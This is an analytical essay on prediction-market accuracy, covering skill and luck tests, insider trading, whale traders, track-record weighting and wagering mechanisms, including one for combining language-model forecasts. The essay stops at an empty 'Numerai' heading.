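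Suppose someone makes ten separate $100 bets at 50 cents and wins eight. The profit is $600, but choosing the direction of each bet at random would do at least that well 5.5% of the time, so this person counts as lucky under the test. With nine wins the figure falls to 1.1%, and the person counts as skilled. Someone who instead makes $9,000 on one long shot and loses $100 on each of nine other bets has a much larger profit of $8,100, but still counts as lucky, because half of the random versions include the big win and do at least as well.

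Of all accounts, 3.14% were skilled winners, 29.0% were lucky winners, 61.4% were unlucky losers, 6.4% lost more than chance could easily explain, and the remaining 0.1% were market makers. The skilled group's orders predicted both the next price change and the final outcome. In City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, one of the researchers presents this as evidence for the wisdom of an informed minority rather than of the crowd.

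The 3.14% alone would not establish much, because a 5% threshold lets up to 5% of people through by luck. Many accounts also have too few bets to pass at all. Someone guessing on four equal bets has a one in 16 chance of winning them all, which is above the 5% threshold. The better evidence is that accounts kept performing well. The researchers split the events at random, ran the test on one part, and found that 44% of the accounts that qualified as skilled there qualified again on the other part, compared with about 10% for mutual-fund managers. If people without skill pass the second test at most 5% of the time, at least two in five of the accounts that passed the first must have had real skill.

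That estimate assumes that luck in one event is unrelated to luck in another. But someone who backed Republicans in dozens of contests in 2024 won most of those bets for much the same reason. A random split puts some of those bets in each part, so one piece of luck can look like lasting skill. Testing on later events would be a stricter check.

Over three years, skilled winners and market makers together took a little over 30% of all gains. About 69% went to lucky winners, whose success looks like chance. Skilled winners and market makers gained roughly four times as much per account, so money does move towards skill. But a large balance is still a poor sign of ability, because most of the gains went to lucky winners.

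### A skilled minority and a rich minority

According to both Kalshi's and Polymarket's figures, a few traders have the most influence, but it makes a big difference whether they have it because they are often right or because they are rich.

Skilled traders bet when they think the price is wrong and stay out when they have no advantage, so their weight changes from question to question. But a rich trader can bring the same weight to every question. Skilled traders also limit one another's mistakes, because they can profit by correcting them.

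The number of large traders also affects accuracy. Suppose 400 traders share 79% of the weight equally, and each is typically off by 10 points, independently of the others. Their combined errors typically shift the price by only about 0.4 points. If one equally accurate trader held the whole 79%, that trader's error would typically shift the price by 7.9 points. A report that "a tiny minority" holds 79% would be true of both markets. But the 400 traders would lose much of their advantage if they used the same polls or the same model.

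Large traders resemble one another in some ways. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* compared Polymarket wallets that bought only Trump contracts in September 2024 with wallets that bought only Harris contracts. It measured how differently the two sides spread their money across topics outside the election market in October, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The difference was 0.07 among the largest buyers, who had spent at least $2,788, and 0.28 among the smallest, who had spent at most $1.09.

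The difference in those dollar amounts could be due to chance, although several comparisons that weighted each wallet equally gave stronger statistical evidence. The study did not examine accuracy. Large traders' similar choices of topic could mean that they are seeking profit rather than supporting a side, as Crane and Strumpf found on Kalshi, or that they share habits and sources, which would reduce the diversity that makes a crowd useful.

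The skilled minority also depends on other traders. The 67% of Polymarket accounts that lost money paid for the winners' gains, as Hanson's argument about sheep and wolves requires. In *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds*, Brown and Yang used a natural experiment in tennis betting. The Queen's Club tournament is held every year and clashes with a major football tournament every other year. Betting prices on the tennis were significantly less informative when football drew people away. This is evidence against the idea that a few experts are enough, though it doesn't show that unskilled bettors improve prices, because some of the people who left may have been skilled.

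### What inside information does to "skill"

Sign randomisation tests whether a trader picks the right side, but not why. Nechepurenko notes that a bettor who follows basketball injuries closely, someone with a good weather model and an official with secret information could all pass. Sports and politics each make up about 35% of Polymarket's volume and crypto 19%, so a single list of skilled winners mixes very different kinds of knowledge.

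The test can also miss insiders who bet on only one event. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In April, prosecutors charged an Army master sergeant, Gannon Van Dyke, with using classified information about the operation to make about $409,881 from 13 Polymarket trades. Gómez-Cram and colleagues examined three accounts that had bet heavily on Maduro's removal. One account's profit matched the figure in the indictment to the dollar. Their test classified all three as lucky winners, because a test of this kind cannot detect skill from bets on a single event.

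A separate rule for suspected insiders flags accounts opened within a week before an event, used only for that event and then abandoned, with at least $1,000 of trading and $1,000 of profit. It caught 1,950 accounts with an average profit of about $15,000. Some may have belonged to newcomers attracted by a big story, or to people collecting sign-up rewards. The rule would miss insiders who used older accounts or bet on more than one event.

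The flagged accounts' orders predicted how events turned out, partly because the rule only picks accounts that made money. However, their trading did not significantly reduce the error in prices. Hanson's defence of insider trading depends on it making prices more accurate. Some libertarians also call such trading "a feature, not a bug", according to Fortune (2026). Congressman Ritchie Torres, who introduced a bill against trading by government employees, replied that it corrupts government as well as the market.

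Insiders probably explain some accurate prices, most likely in markets on secret military decisions. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) covered all settled markets on the platform and found signs that some traders had better information than others, especially in markets on military activity. Mitts and Ofir, whose work Nechepurenko summarises, looked for unusually large, well-timed and profitable bets, and put the suspicious profits at about $143 million. That is about 1% of the volume in Gómez-Cram and colleagues' data, though the periods differ slightly. Insiders are a much less plausible explanation for accurate election prices, because nobody knows the result in advance.

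Nechepurenko proposes measuring how much of the news reached the price early:

leakage = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final value − opening price)

If a contract that pays $1 opens at 20 cents and trades at 60 just before the public learns that the event has happened, 40 cents of the 80-cent rise came before the news, so the leakage is 50%. Leakage was 11% for a market on whether US forces would enter Iran by 30 April 2026. That was the only one of the 18 markets in its group with good enough data to score, so the method cannot yet measure how much insiders contribute overall.

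Even when an insider makes a price more accurate, that success is little evidence of how much weight the insider deserves in later markets. A soldier who knows the date of a raid should have nearly all the weight on that question, but no special weight on the next football match or election. The soldier can still stake the winnings in any market, and so gain influence over questions on which he has no private information. Wealth from outside the market creates the same problem.

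### Large trades and timid prices

The main evidence against concentration comes from calibration. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared prices with outcomes on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025, using 353 million trades. Le fitted a curve that turns a price p into the frequency with which events at that price happened:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = a + b × ln(p/(1 − p))

P is the actual frequency, b is the slope, and a, which is zero in the examples below, shifts the whole curve. A slope of 1 means prices match frequencies. A slope above 1 means prices are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme.

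In Kalshi's political markets, the calibration slope was 1.19 for single-contract trades and 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts. At those slopes, an event priced at 70 cents would happen about 73% of the time for the small trades and 81% for the large ones.

| Markets | Slope, single-contract trades | Slope, trades over 100 contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, politics | 1.19 | 1.74 |
| Kalshi, sports | 1.00 | 1.01 |
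| Kalshi, crypto | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Kalshi, weather | 0.96 | 0.89 |

The gap in politics on Kalshi held up in several checks. Prices tend to be too close to 50% long before an event, so large trades would look less accurate if people made them earlier, but people made them later. The gap appeared at every time before the event that Le examined. It also held up when Le resampled whole events instead of single trades, which matters because thousands of trades on one election share one outcome. On Polymarket the political gap was smaller and did not hold up under resampling by market.

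Le found that prices in political markets were more accurate when every trade counted equally than when trades were weighted by size. This is the closest the field data come to a direct comparison of the two methods.

That result is limited evidence about very large traders, because the threshold for a "large" trade was only 101 contracts. At 70 cents each, 101 contracts cost about $71, and trades of at least that size made up 94% of Kalshi's political volume. Le could also see trades but not who made them, so one person could have split a large order into small ones.

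If a contract that should cost 81 cents sells for 70, the seller has made a bad bet and the buyer a good one, so the figures can't show whether large traders were holding the price down or taking advantage of a price that others had held down. Le hypothesizes that strong convictions on both sides may keep political prices near the middle. Quantpedia's *How Wise is the Crowd in Prediction Markets*, a summary of separate research by Deleep and colleagues, advises traders to adjust for the ideological bias of oversized positions.

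Crane and Strumpf's results are compatible with prices being too close to 50%. With a slope of 1.74, a price of 57 cents for Trump would correspond to a 62% chance, so Kalshi's price could have been too low and still have beaten poll-based models that stood at 50% or 51%. Le mentions limits on position size as a possible remedy but does not recommend them, since large trades may also carry information.

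### Two whales

Traders with a lot of money and a fixed view are rare, and two examples show how differently they can affect prices.

On Intrade in 2012, one account made more than a third of all bets on Mitt Romney to win and about a fifth of the bets on Barack Obama to lose. According to Rothschild and Sethi, its owner's standing orders were so large that they formed a "firewall", and anyone who wanted to push Romney's price down had to fill all of them first. For the last few months of the campaign, Obama's contract was 5 to 10 points cheaper on Intrade than on Betfair.

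Traders could have profited by buying Obama on Intrade and selling him on Betfair, but they would have had to put up money on both exchanges, convert between dollars and pounds, and pay Betfair 2% to 5% of any winnings there. Account D, the most profitable account betting against Romney, risked less than a third as much as Account B.

On election day, Intrade's prices stayed almost still for hours while Betfair's moved sharply. Just as voting ended in Colorado, the owner of account B withdrew their orders, and Intrade's price immediately jumped to match Betfair's. This is unusually direct evidence of one trader's influence on a price. Obama won, and account B lost $6.9 million. Rothschild and Sethi suspect the trader was trying to help Romney's fundraising, morale and turnout by making his chances look better, though they can't prove a motive.

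In 2024 a French trader known as Théo placed about $30 million on Trump through several Polymarket accounts. Sethi told the Wall Street Journal that manipulation was the likely reason for Polymarket's high Trump price. Crane and Strumpf recount that Sethi withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once the trader's identity and motive were known. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *The French ‘whale’ who made massive pro-Trump bets*, reported that the trader was seeking profit. CoinJournal's *Polymarket under scrutiny in France after trader made $50M on Trump’s win* says that he relied on private "neighbour" polls, which ask people how they expect their neighbours to vote, and puts his winnings at nearly $50 million. CryptoSlate's *French trader netted $79 million from Donald Trump wagers on Polymarket* puts them at about $79 million.

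If that account is right, his stake reflected information he had paid for, which fits Siemroth's point that research pays better for richer people.

Whether Théo made the price more accurate is harder to say. Polymarket's average Trump price in the last month was 59.5%, against 57.1% on Kalshi. Crane and Strumpf don't try to estimate how much of that difference his bets caused. If they caused all of it, Polymarket's price was more accurate than Kalshi's only if Trump's real chance was above 58.3%, the midpoint of the two prices. Trump's win is weak evidence about that. If Théo thought Trump had a 90% chance, the win was only about 1.5 times as likely on his view as on the market's.

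A system that weights people by stake would have treated the two traders alike, because both bet millions on one side and held their positions. A record of earlier forecasts might have distinguished them, but account B had hardly any settled bets in its market until the night it lost everything.

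## Money compared with track record as a source of weight

A record of past forecasts can set people's weights directly, without a stake. Play money is a middle option between staking real money and using a track record. A play-money exchange works like a real-money one, except that traders usually can't bring in outside wealth.

### Play money as a running score

*Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared two websites that listed the same contracts on American football games. TradeSports took real money. NewsFutures gave each new member a small play-money balance and let those with the most play money bid for monthly prizes worth a few hundred dollars. For 208 games in autumn 2003, the researchers recorded each site's last price before noon on game day.

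The two markets were about equally accurate. TradeSports, which used real money, had a Brier score of 0.219, and NewsFutures, which used play money, had a score of 0.218. Both had a log loss of 0.631. The researchers also entered both sets of prices in a forecasting contest against 1,947 people. After 14 weeks the play-money prices ranked 11th and the real-money prices 12th, while the contestants' average forecast ranked 39th.

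The two sites' tie on accuracy over 208 games doesn't rule out a small difference between them. Their prices for the same team typically differed by only 3.4 points. Even if one site had been exactly right about every team's chances, the other's expected Brier score would have been only about 0.002 worse, and luck can easily hide a gap that small. Football also suits a market without money, because reporters and bookmakers have already done much of the research.

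Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects of real money cancelled out. It gives people more reason to look for information, but it also gives more weight to people who are rich for unrelated reasons, such as an inheritance. On a play-money exchange, the only way to build up a large balance is to forecast well, so the balance reflects the forecaster's track record. If two Kelly bettors start with equal balances and one has a log loss 0.02 lower per question, that bettor will have about 7.4 times as much money after 100 questions.

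Balances on NewsFutures were an imperfect track record because the site topped up anyone whose balance fell too low, so poor forecasters never lost all their influence. Some skilled traders had built up 20,000 times the starting allowance.

### Polls weighted by past accuracy

The largest experiments come from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Its volunteers answered questions about world politics and economics. Some traded in prediction markets, and others took part in prediction polls, where people state probabilities and receive Brier scores, and a formula combines their forecasts.

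*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) reports an experiment that randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or polls to forecast 261 events over two seasons. Market prices were more accurate than the plain mean of the poll forecasts in both seasons. But polls of people working in teams beat the market once the formula for combining forecasts gave more weight to recent ones and to people with better records, and then recalibrated the result. Their advantage was largest early in long-running questions. Philip Tetlock, one of the project's researchers, told Penn Almanac, in *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets*, that in theory markets should "always win".

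Recalibration here mostly means pushing the combined forecast away from 50%, or extremising it. The project's formula turned a probability p into

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where a is a number above 1, estimated from earlier seasons. With a = 2, a forecast of 0.70 becomes 0.84, which is what two agreeing and independent 70% signals justify. Extremising therefore corrects the excessive caution of a plain average, and has nothing to do with who is the better forecaster.

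This evidence doesn't show what happens when rich outsiders can bet, because the project's markets used play money and every trader started with $10,000 of it. Both methods weighted people by their records, the markets through earnings and the other method through a formula.

### Asking traders what they believe

In the third season, the project made 535 traders in one market state their probability for an event every time they placed an order. This gave both a price and a set of stated beliefs from the same people, with the same information, on 113 yes-or-no questions. The scores below use the original form of the Brier score, which adds the squared errors for yes and for no, so they are double the scores used elsewhere. A forecast of 50% always gets 0.5.

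| Forecast | Brier score, 0 to 2 (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Plain mean of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Mean of the most recent fifth of beliefs | 0.249 |
| The same, weighted by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| The same, then extremised | 0.210 |

Weighting by past accuracy cut the score by 0.032, slightly less than dropping old forecasts did. The final lead over the market price, 0.017, could easily be chance. But the average of the price and the final version of the beliefs beat the price alone on 85% of the questions, which is unlikely to be chance, so the traders knew something that their trades had not put into the price.

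Stated beliefs did best when a question had months left to run, and prices did best just before it settled. Unfilled orders might have explained this, since they don't affect the price, but adding the beliefs attached to them did not improve the combined forecast.

The formula gave each person a score between 0.1 and 1 for past accuracy and raised it to the fourth power, so a person scoring 1 counted 10,000 times as much as a person scoring 0.1. Such a large ratio does little harm when many people score near the top. If 100 people's scores were spread evenly from 0.1 to 1, for example, the effective number of forecasters would still be about 40.

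### Small crowds with good records

Organisers can also use track records to choose who takes part. After each season, the project invited the top 2% of each group to become "superforecasters". It ranked poll participants by Brier score and traders by earnings. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared these superforecasters with everyone else on the 136 questions of the fourth season, in markets and in team polls.

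| Group | People | Brier score, 0 to 2 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Elite, team polls | 139 | 0.156 |
| Elite, market | 122 | 0.173 |
| Others, team polls | 430 | 0.203 |
| Others, market | 404 | 0.215 |

Choosing elite forecasters improved the score by about 0.045, or 21%, while choosing polls over markets improved it by 0.015, which could be chance. Selection also improved accuracy more than weighting did. The unweighted average of the elite poll forecasts scored 0.166 (lower is better), compared with 0.203 for the other poll participants, even though the formula for the others gave the most accurate person about 16 times the weight of a middling one. Two elite teams, with 24 to 28 people between them, averaged 0.176, almost as good as all ten.

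The markets here used Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, whereas the 2017 study had used ordinary exchanges. Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,300 people to the two designs for the 147 questions of the third season. Hanson's rule was more accurate, scoring 0.211 against 0.245 for the ordinary exchange (lower is better), with the largest gaps on questions that drew few traders. The change in design probably explains why polls beat markets in the 2017 study but only tied with them in the later one.

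Forecasting skill also lasted from one season to the next. Among people outside the elite, the correlation between ranks in consecutive seasons was 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets, both far above the 0.03 to 0.04 that Becker found for guessing quantities in pictures. Earnings are a noisier record of skill than Brier scores because one large bet can decide a trader's rank for the season. This difference disappeared at the very top. New superforecasters chosen for their trading profits did as well in the next season's polls as those chosen for their Brier scores, though only 21 people were chosen for their profits.

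Returning superforecasters chose between the market and the polls, and 85 of 107 chose the polls, so the elite were not a random sample placed in different conditions. More importantly, the project had already removed its proven best forecasters from the "others", and 62% of those who remained were new that season. The study shows that the best 2% beat the remaining 98%, but it did not test them against an open market that contained both groups.

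### Hanson on elite-only markets

Hanson applied this result to finance in Overcoming Bias' *Elite-Only Financial Markets* (2024). If small crowds of proven forecasters are more accurate, letting only proven speculators influence stock prices might make those prices more accurate too. He imagined contests in which applicants trade with pretend money and only the top 2% win the right to speculate in the real market. People who need to trade for other reasons, such as saving for retirement, would use slower auctions or justify their trades to a regulator.

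He then argued against adopting the idea for public institutions, for three reasons. Winning speculators earn most of their profits from less skilled speculators, so if only the elite could trade, they would compete for much less money and do less research unless someone subsidised them. Contestants could also pay others for winning trades, which would turn the contest into an auction. And whoever certifies the elite would come under pressure to favour insiders, especially if prices were used to settle questions of law or policy. Hanson recommends letting as many people as possible trade in public markets, though he would be more willing to restrict entry if he ran markets for a private owner.

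Several readers of Overcoming Bias objected that a market selects its own elite over time, because accurate traders grow richer and crowd out the rest. One wondered whether the study's markets had not run long enough. Another concluded that exchanges should remove their limits on how much each person can trade. Hanson replied that an open market does select, but that choosing people explicitly was faster and might exclude more weak forecasters.

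In the study, the elite market's log loss was 0.300 and the other market's was 0.350. Suppose the elite started with 2% of the money in a combined market and each group made Kelly bets on its own forecast. The elite's money would grow relative to the others' by 0.05 per question on the logarithmic scale, and would equal the others' after ln 49 / 0.05, or about 78 questions. That is little more than half a season's worth, which supports the objection.

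But the sum holds only if each question settles before the next one opens. The tournament's questions stayed open for a median of 82 days, and traders can't use money staked on one question for another until it settles or they sell early. In a nine-month season, the same dollar could go through about three questions of that length, while explicit selection uses all 136 results at once.

Where contracts settle quickly, money can move much faster. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reports that one startup founder's AI system turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. That is nearly 16 doublings, or one about every 13 days, and the system didn't need a large sum or anyone's approval to start.

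### Platforms with and without money, 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons are less controlled, because platforms rarely list identical questions. To address this, the developer wasabipesto matched 931 markets across Kalshi, Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus for *Calibration City* in 2025. Kalshi led overall by a few percent, and the two real-money exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, did well on sport. Metaculus, where people state probabilities without staking anything, did best on science.

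Manifold, which uses play money, ranked low, but this is little evidence against play-money systems in which people can only earn their weight. Manifold's users could buy mana, the site's currency, with dollars, so a large balance might reflect a good record or a purchase.

Hypermind is a cleaner case because everyone starts with the same play-money balance and nobody gets a refill. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, analysed the exchange's 1,141 settled markets since 2014, on which it had paid €72,000 in prizes, or about €63 a market. Hypermind's prices at the midpoint of each market's life had an average Brier score of 0.119 on a scale of 0 to 1. On selected sets of broadly similar markets, Polymarket scored 0.155 and Kalshi 0.151 after an adjustment for the mix of subjects.

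That lead is weaker than it looks, since the questions, the years and the time left to run all differed. Servan-Schreiber concludes only that the three are "in the same ballpark". He is also an interested party, since he has made his living from prediction markets for 25 years, as he writes in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (2026). Still, if real stakes were essential, a market with €63 in prizes should have done much worse.

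One comparison, Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, does use identical questions. It compared the forecasts of professional superforecasters with Polymarket's prices for 25 interest-rate meetings of four central banks. The superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.102 and Polymarket's was 0.126 (lower is better), and the superforecasters were ahead on 76% of days. However, Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which sells the superforecasters' forecasts, and they already had a strong record on central banks. The sample is also small, especially since a single economic shock can affect several meetings at once.

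Elections are an even weaker test. firstsigma's *What can we learn from scoring different election forecasts* reports that in the 2022 US midterms, Metaculus scored best, Manifold was near the average, and Polymarket and PredictIt were below it. It estimates that a similar result would have to recur 10 to 50 times before anyone could treat it as more than luck.

### What a track record cannot supply

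The most obvious weakness of weighting by record is that it needs many settled questions. A newcomer has none, and a question about 2035 will add nothing to anyone's record until 2035. Atanasov and colleagues say the main remaining challenge is identifying good forecasters who have little or no history. Formulas can use other clues in the meantime. The project's formulas gave some weight to intelligence tests, political knowledge and time spent on the site, but these mattered much less than past accuracy.

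A good track record in one subject may also not predict good judgement in another. The tournament's questions were about geopolitics, economics and public health, and were all due to settle fairly soon. People who excelled at them may not excel at forecasting long-term trends or rare events, and the researchers left both for future work. Weighting by money makes this problem worse, because winnings from one subject count in full on any other. A formula based on track record can keep a separate score for each subject, though each score then rests on fewer questions.

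Real money still has an advantage in paying for research, but only where there is money to win. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) observes that a story must already be big to attract enough traders for a useful probability, and that markets on health and climate have not done well.

Finally, a poll gives people with secret information little reason to reveal it and little influence if they do. The Good Judgment Project paid a $250 gift certificate to anyone who made 25 forecasts in a season, however accurate they were. Suppose 99 people put an event at 20% and a newcomer knows for certain that it will happen. An equally weighted poll moves from 20% to 20.8%, and one that gives newcomers less weight moves less. In a market run on Hanson's rule with b = 100, the newcomer can push the price from 0.20 to 0.95 for $277 and make a $156 profit when the event happens.

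## Wagering mechanisms and staked forecasting tournaments

In a wagering mechanism, each participant submits a forecast along with a wager, so the organiser has everyone's forecast, including those backed by a single dollar. A prediction market shows a price but doesn't collect individual forecasts. An informed trader with little money may hardly move that price, and a trader who agrees with it has no reason to trade.

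Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, looked for a way of dividing the pot that needs no sponsor. Their weighted-score mechanism returns each wager plus or minus

payout = own wager × (own score − wager-weighted mean score)

The score can come from any proper scoring rule that runs from 0 to 1. The example below uses 1 minus the squared error, so a higher score is better. Ana, Ben and Chloe have the same money and beliefs as they had in the Kelly market.

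| Participant | Wager | Forecast | Score after a yes | Payout after a yes | Payout after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $80 | 0.3 | 0.51 | −$6.80 | +$7.60 |
| Ben | $10 | 0.7 | 0.91 | +$3.15 | −$3.05 |
| Chloe | $10 | 0.8 | 0.96 | +$3.65 | −$4.55 |

If the outcome is yes, the wager-weighted mean score is 0.595. Ana scored 0.085 less than that, so she loses 0.085 × $80 = $6.80. If all three carry their money over to a similar question and wagers serve as weights, the combined forecast moves only from 0.39 to 0.42, compared with 0.47 in the Kelly market.

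The correction is small because little of the money is at risk. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014) show in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* that the formula amounts to a side bet between every pair of participants. The size of each bet is the product of the two wagers divided by the pot, so Ana and Ben bet 80 × 10 / 100 = $8. Ana pays Ben that sum times the gap between their squared errors, or $3.20, and by the same rule pays Chloe $3.60. If the true chance is 0.7, one question cuts Ana's expected share of the money from 80% to 77.5%, compared with 71% in the Kelly market.

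### What the formula guarantees

Payouts always add up to zero, so the organiser neither gains nor loses money. Honest forecasts are best for anyone who cares only about average profit. Ana's forecast affects her payout only through her own score, which comes from a proper scoring rule and is multiplied by 80 × (1 − 0.8) = 16, whatever the others forecast.

A bettor gains nothing by splitting a wager between accounts. If Ana opened eight accounts with $10 in each and gave the same forecast in all of them, she would lose 85 cents per account, or $6.80 in total. Lambert and colleagues also proved that no essentially different formula can balance the budget, reward honesty, disregard bettors' identities, resist splitting and ensure that one person's better forecast never helps a rival, all at once.

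The guarantee of honesty assumes that people don't revise their beliefs when they learn what others have wagered. According to the 2014 paper, people who do revise them have a slight incentive to misreport. This incentive disappears as each person's share of the money shrinks towards zero, so the result offers little reassurance when one person has 80% of the money.

### Free money and small losses

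The mechanism can also reward people who know nothing. Chen, Devanur and colleagues noticed in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* that whenever participants disagree, some forecasts earn a profit whatever happens. Suppose Dan joins the three with $10 and repeats their wager-weighted average forecast, 0.39. His squared error is 0.372 after a yes and 0.152 after a no, while the others' weighted mean is 0.405 and 0.185. His error is 0.033 lower either way, so he is certain to earn 30 cents. Any forecast between about 0.364 and 0.430 would also guarantee him a profit.

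The 0.033 is the crowd's diversity. The mechanism pays it to whoever copies the average, although that person has added no information. Dan does have to guess the average, because everyone submits at the same time.

Losses are usually small too. Forecasters can lose their whole wager only if they give a probability of 0 or 1, and nobody can earn more than 100% on it. If the outcome is yes, Ana loses 8.5% of her $80 wager. *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2018) reports an earlier proof that no fixed formula can be truthful, unsubsidised and worth joining while also putting enough money at risk to rule out further profitable side bets.

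Their solution is a lottery. Participants get tickets in proportion to what the formula would have returned to them, and one ticket wins the whole pot. If the outcome were yes, Ana would have a 73.2% chance of winning $100 and a 26.8% chance of losing everything. Average payouts stay the same, and participants now risk losing all they staked. But the lottery would be a poor way to set weights for the next question, because the winner would hold all the money and the effective number of forecasters would be 1 after every draw.

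A balanced budget also makes forecasts hard to keep secret. Cummings, Pennock and Vaughan (2016) point out in *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* that all the other participants can add up their payouts and work out the remaining person's. They propose randomising payouts slightly and balancing the budget only on average. Their upper limit on the luck this adds to a payout is proportional to 1 divided by the square root of the effective number of forecasters, so protecting privacy can add the most luck when a few forecasters have most of the money.

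### Why the best wager is everything or nothing

Suppose a participant wagers w and the others wager B in total. Let A be the participant's expected lead, meaning their own expected score minus the wager-weighted mean of the others' scores. The weighted-score formula then gives

expected payout = A × w × B / (w + B)

A participant who expects to outscore the others has a higher expected payout the more they wager, so their best wager is as much as they have or the rules allow. A participant who expects to score lower than the others should wager nothing. Someone who expects to lead by 0.01 and someone who expects to lead by 0.30 should both wager the maximum, so their wagers reveal how much money they have and whether they think they are better than the others, but not by how much.

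A wager may not reveal how confident a forecaster is. Under a proper scoring rule, people who trust their own forecast always expect it to score at least as well as any other. If everyone trusts their own forecast and is indifferent to risk, they all wager everything they have, and forecasts are weighted by wealth. People who dislike risk would hold some money back, but then their wagers would also reflect their attitude to risk.

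Under the same formula, a wealthy bettor can dominate the forecast at little cost. The factor w × B / (w + B) is always less than B, so nobody can lose more than the others have wagered. Suppose the others wager $20 in total on a forecast of 0.5, which is the true probability, and a wealthy bettor wagers $1,000 on 0.9. The wager-weighted forecast rises to 0.89, and the wealthy bettor loses $3.14 on average. The bettor needs $1,000 to place the wager but gets nearly all of it back.

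Lambert and colleagues count it as an advantage that the organiser receives separate forecasts and can weight them by past performance or discard outliers. They don't propose using wagers as weights, and they assume that people have already decided how much to wager. But wagers are a convenient choice of weight because the organiser already has them. In *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022), Raja, Pinson and colleagues designed a platform on which a client, such as a wind farm that wants a better estimate of its output, pays for forecasts. The operator combines the forecasts using the wagers as weights, on the view that a wager reflects the seller's confidence. Each task starts afresh, so a seller's past performance has no effect on their weight.

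### Charging for large wagers

Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, propose a repair called WALLA. They have in mind several language models, run by different companies, that answer the same question. Each may have private documents or special training, and nobody outside can see how much a model knows about a particular question. The payout becomes

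payout = own wager × (own score − the others' score − c × own wager)

The others' score excludes the participant's own forecast and wager. WALLA I uses the wager-weighted mean of the others' scores. WALLA II instead scores the others' average forecast, which removes Dan's free profit, but a rival's better forecast can then sometimes raise a participant's payout. In both versions, participants still do best by reporting honestly, even when they learn from one another.

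The last term is a charge that grows with the square of the wager. A participant with expected lead A now expects A × w − c × w². The first extra dollar adds almost A to this and each later dollar adds less, until the gain reaches zero at

best wager = A / (2c)

Someone who expects twice the lead wagers twice as much, and someone who expects to trail wagers nothing. Wealth affects the wager only if a participant can't afford the best one. However, the organiser may have to add money. With scores between 0 and 1, it can lose at most 1/(4c), however many people take part.

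Suppose c is 0.01, which caps the organiser's loss at $25. If Ana, Ben and Chloe each trust their own forecast and respond to one another's wagers under WALLA I, they settle on about $11, $4.60 and $8.90. Ana's other $69 no longer counts, so her weight falls from 80% to 45%, and the combined forecast rises from 0.39 to 0.56, close to the plain mean of 0.60.

Ana still has the largest weight, though, for the bad reason that she disagrees most with everyone else. People who are sure of themselves expect their biggest lead over the others when they disagree with them most. A person's best wager depends on the lead they believe they have, which matches their real lead only if they have learned from experience how often they are right.

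The repair also weakens if participants can open extra accounts. Luo and colleagues don't include resistance to splitting among the properties they aim for, and the formula doesn't provide it. Dividing a wager equally between k accounts cuts the total charge from cw² to cw²/k. If Ana uses ten accounts and Ben's and Chloe's wagers stay the same, her best total wager rises from $11 to about $20, which raises her weight from 45% to 60% and her expected profit from $1.20 to $1.48. As the number of accounts grows, the charge approaches zero and her payouts approach those of the 2008 formula, under which she should wager everything. WALLA therefore suits a group of known companies better than an anonymous network.

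### Experiments with language models

Luo and colleagues tested the mechanism with four small open models, two trained on medical text. They left the models unchanged and gave each one a small extra network that set a wager from the model's internal state on a question. This network learned only from its own model's payouts. They mainly compared the mechanism with stacked generalisation, in which a central operator has access to the internal states of all the models and learns the best weights directly. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, using WALLA I.

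| Test | Equal weights | WALLA | Centrally learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies of one model, one copy given the relevant medical abstract | 71.7 | 87.0 | 87.8 |
| Four different models, medical exam questions | 76.5 | 81.2 | 82.7 |
| Four different models, general knowledge | 85.2 | 86.8 | 87.1 |
| Four different models, one given the relevant abstract | 76.5 | 82.1 | 84.8 |
| The same, with another model given an irrelevant abstract | 74.6 | 81.2 | 84.4 |

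WALLA achieves most of central learning's gain over equal weights without anyone sharing a model's internal state. Most of the benefit comes when one model has clearly more knowledge than the others. On general knowledge, the best model scored 87.2 alone, so combining four models by either method gave no improvement.

The results were worse on a forecasting test that the researchers built. One copy of a model received evidence about an event and the others had to guess. Error was the distance between the combined forecast and the correct probabilities. With four copies, WALLA's error was 2.2, against 1.3 for centrally learned weights and 25.6 for equal weights. With twelve copies, the figures were 12.6, 1.8 and 48.7. The informed copy always made the largest wager, so the remaining error must have come from the combined small wagers of the other eleven. Weighting each copy by how confident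 its forecast looked gave an error of 70.8, worse than equal weights, because good evidence in this test often showed that the outcome was less certain than it seemed.

These experiments show that a wager can track reliability when participants learn from many settled questions and have no motive but profit. They don't test the effect of unequal wealth, since no model had a limited budget. All four models also lost money on average on the general-knowledge questions, although two of the losses were small enough to be chance. A company whose model kept losing money would probably withdraw it.

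### Numerai

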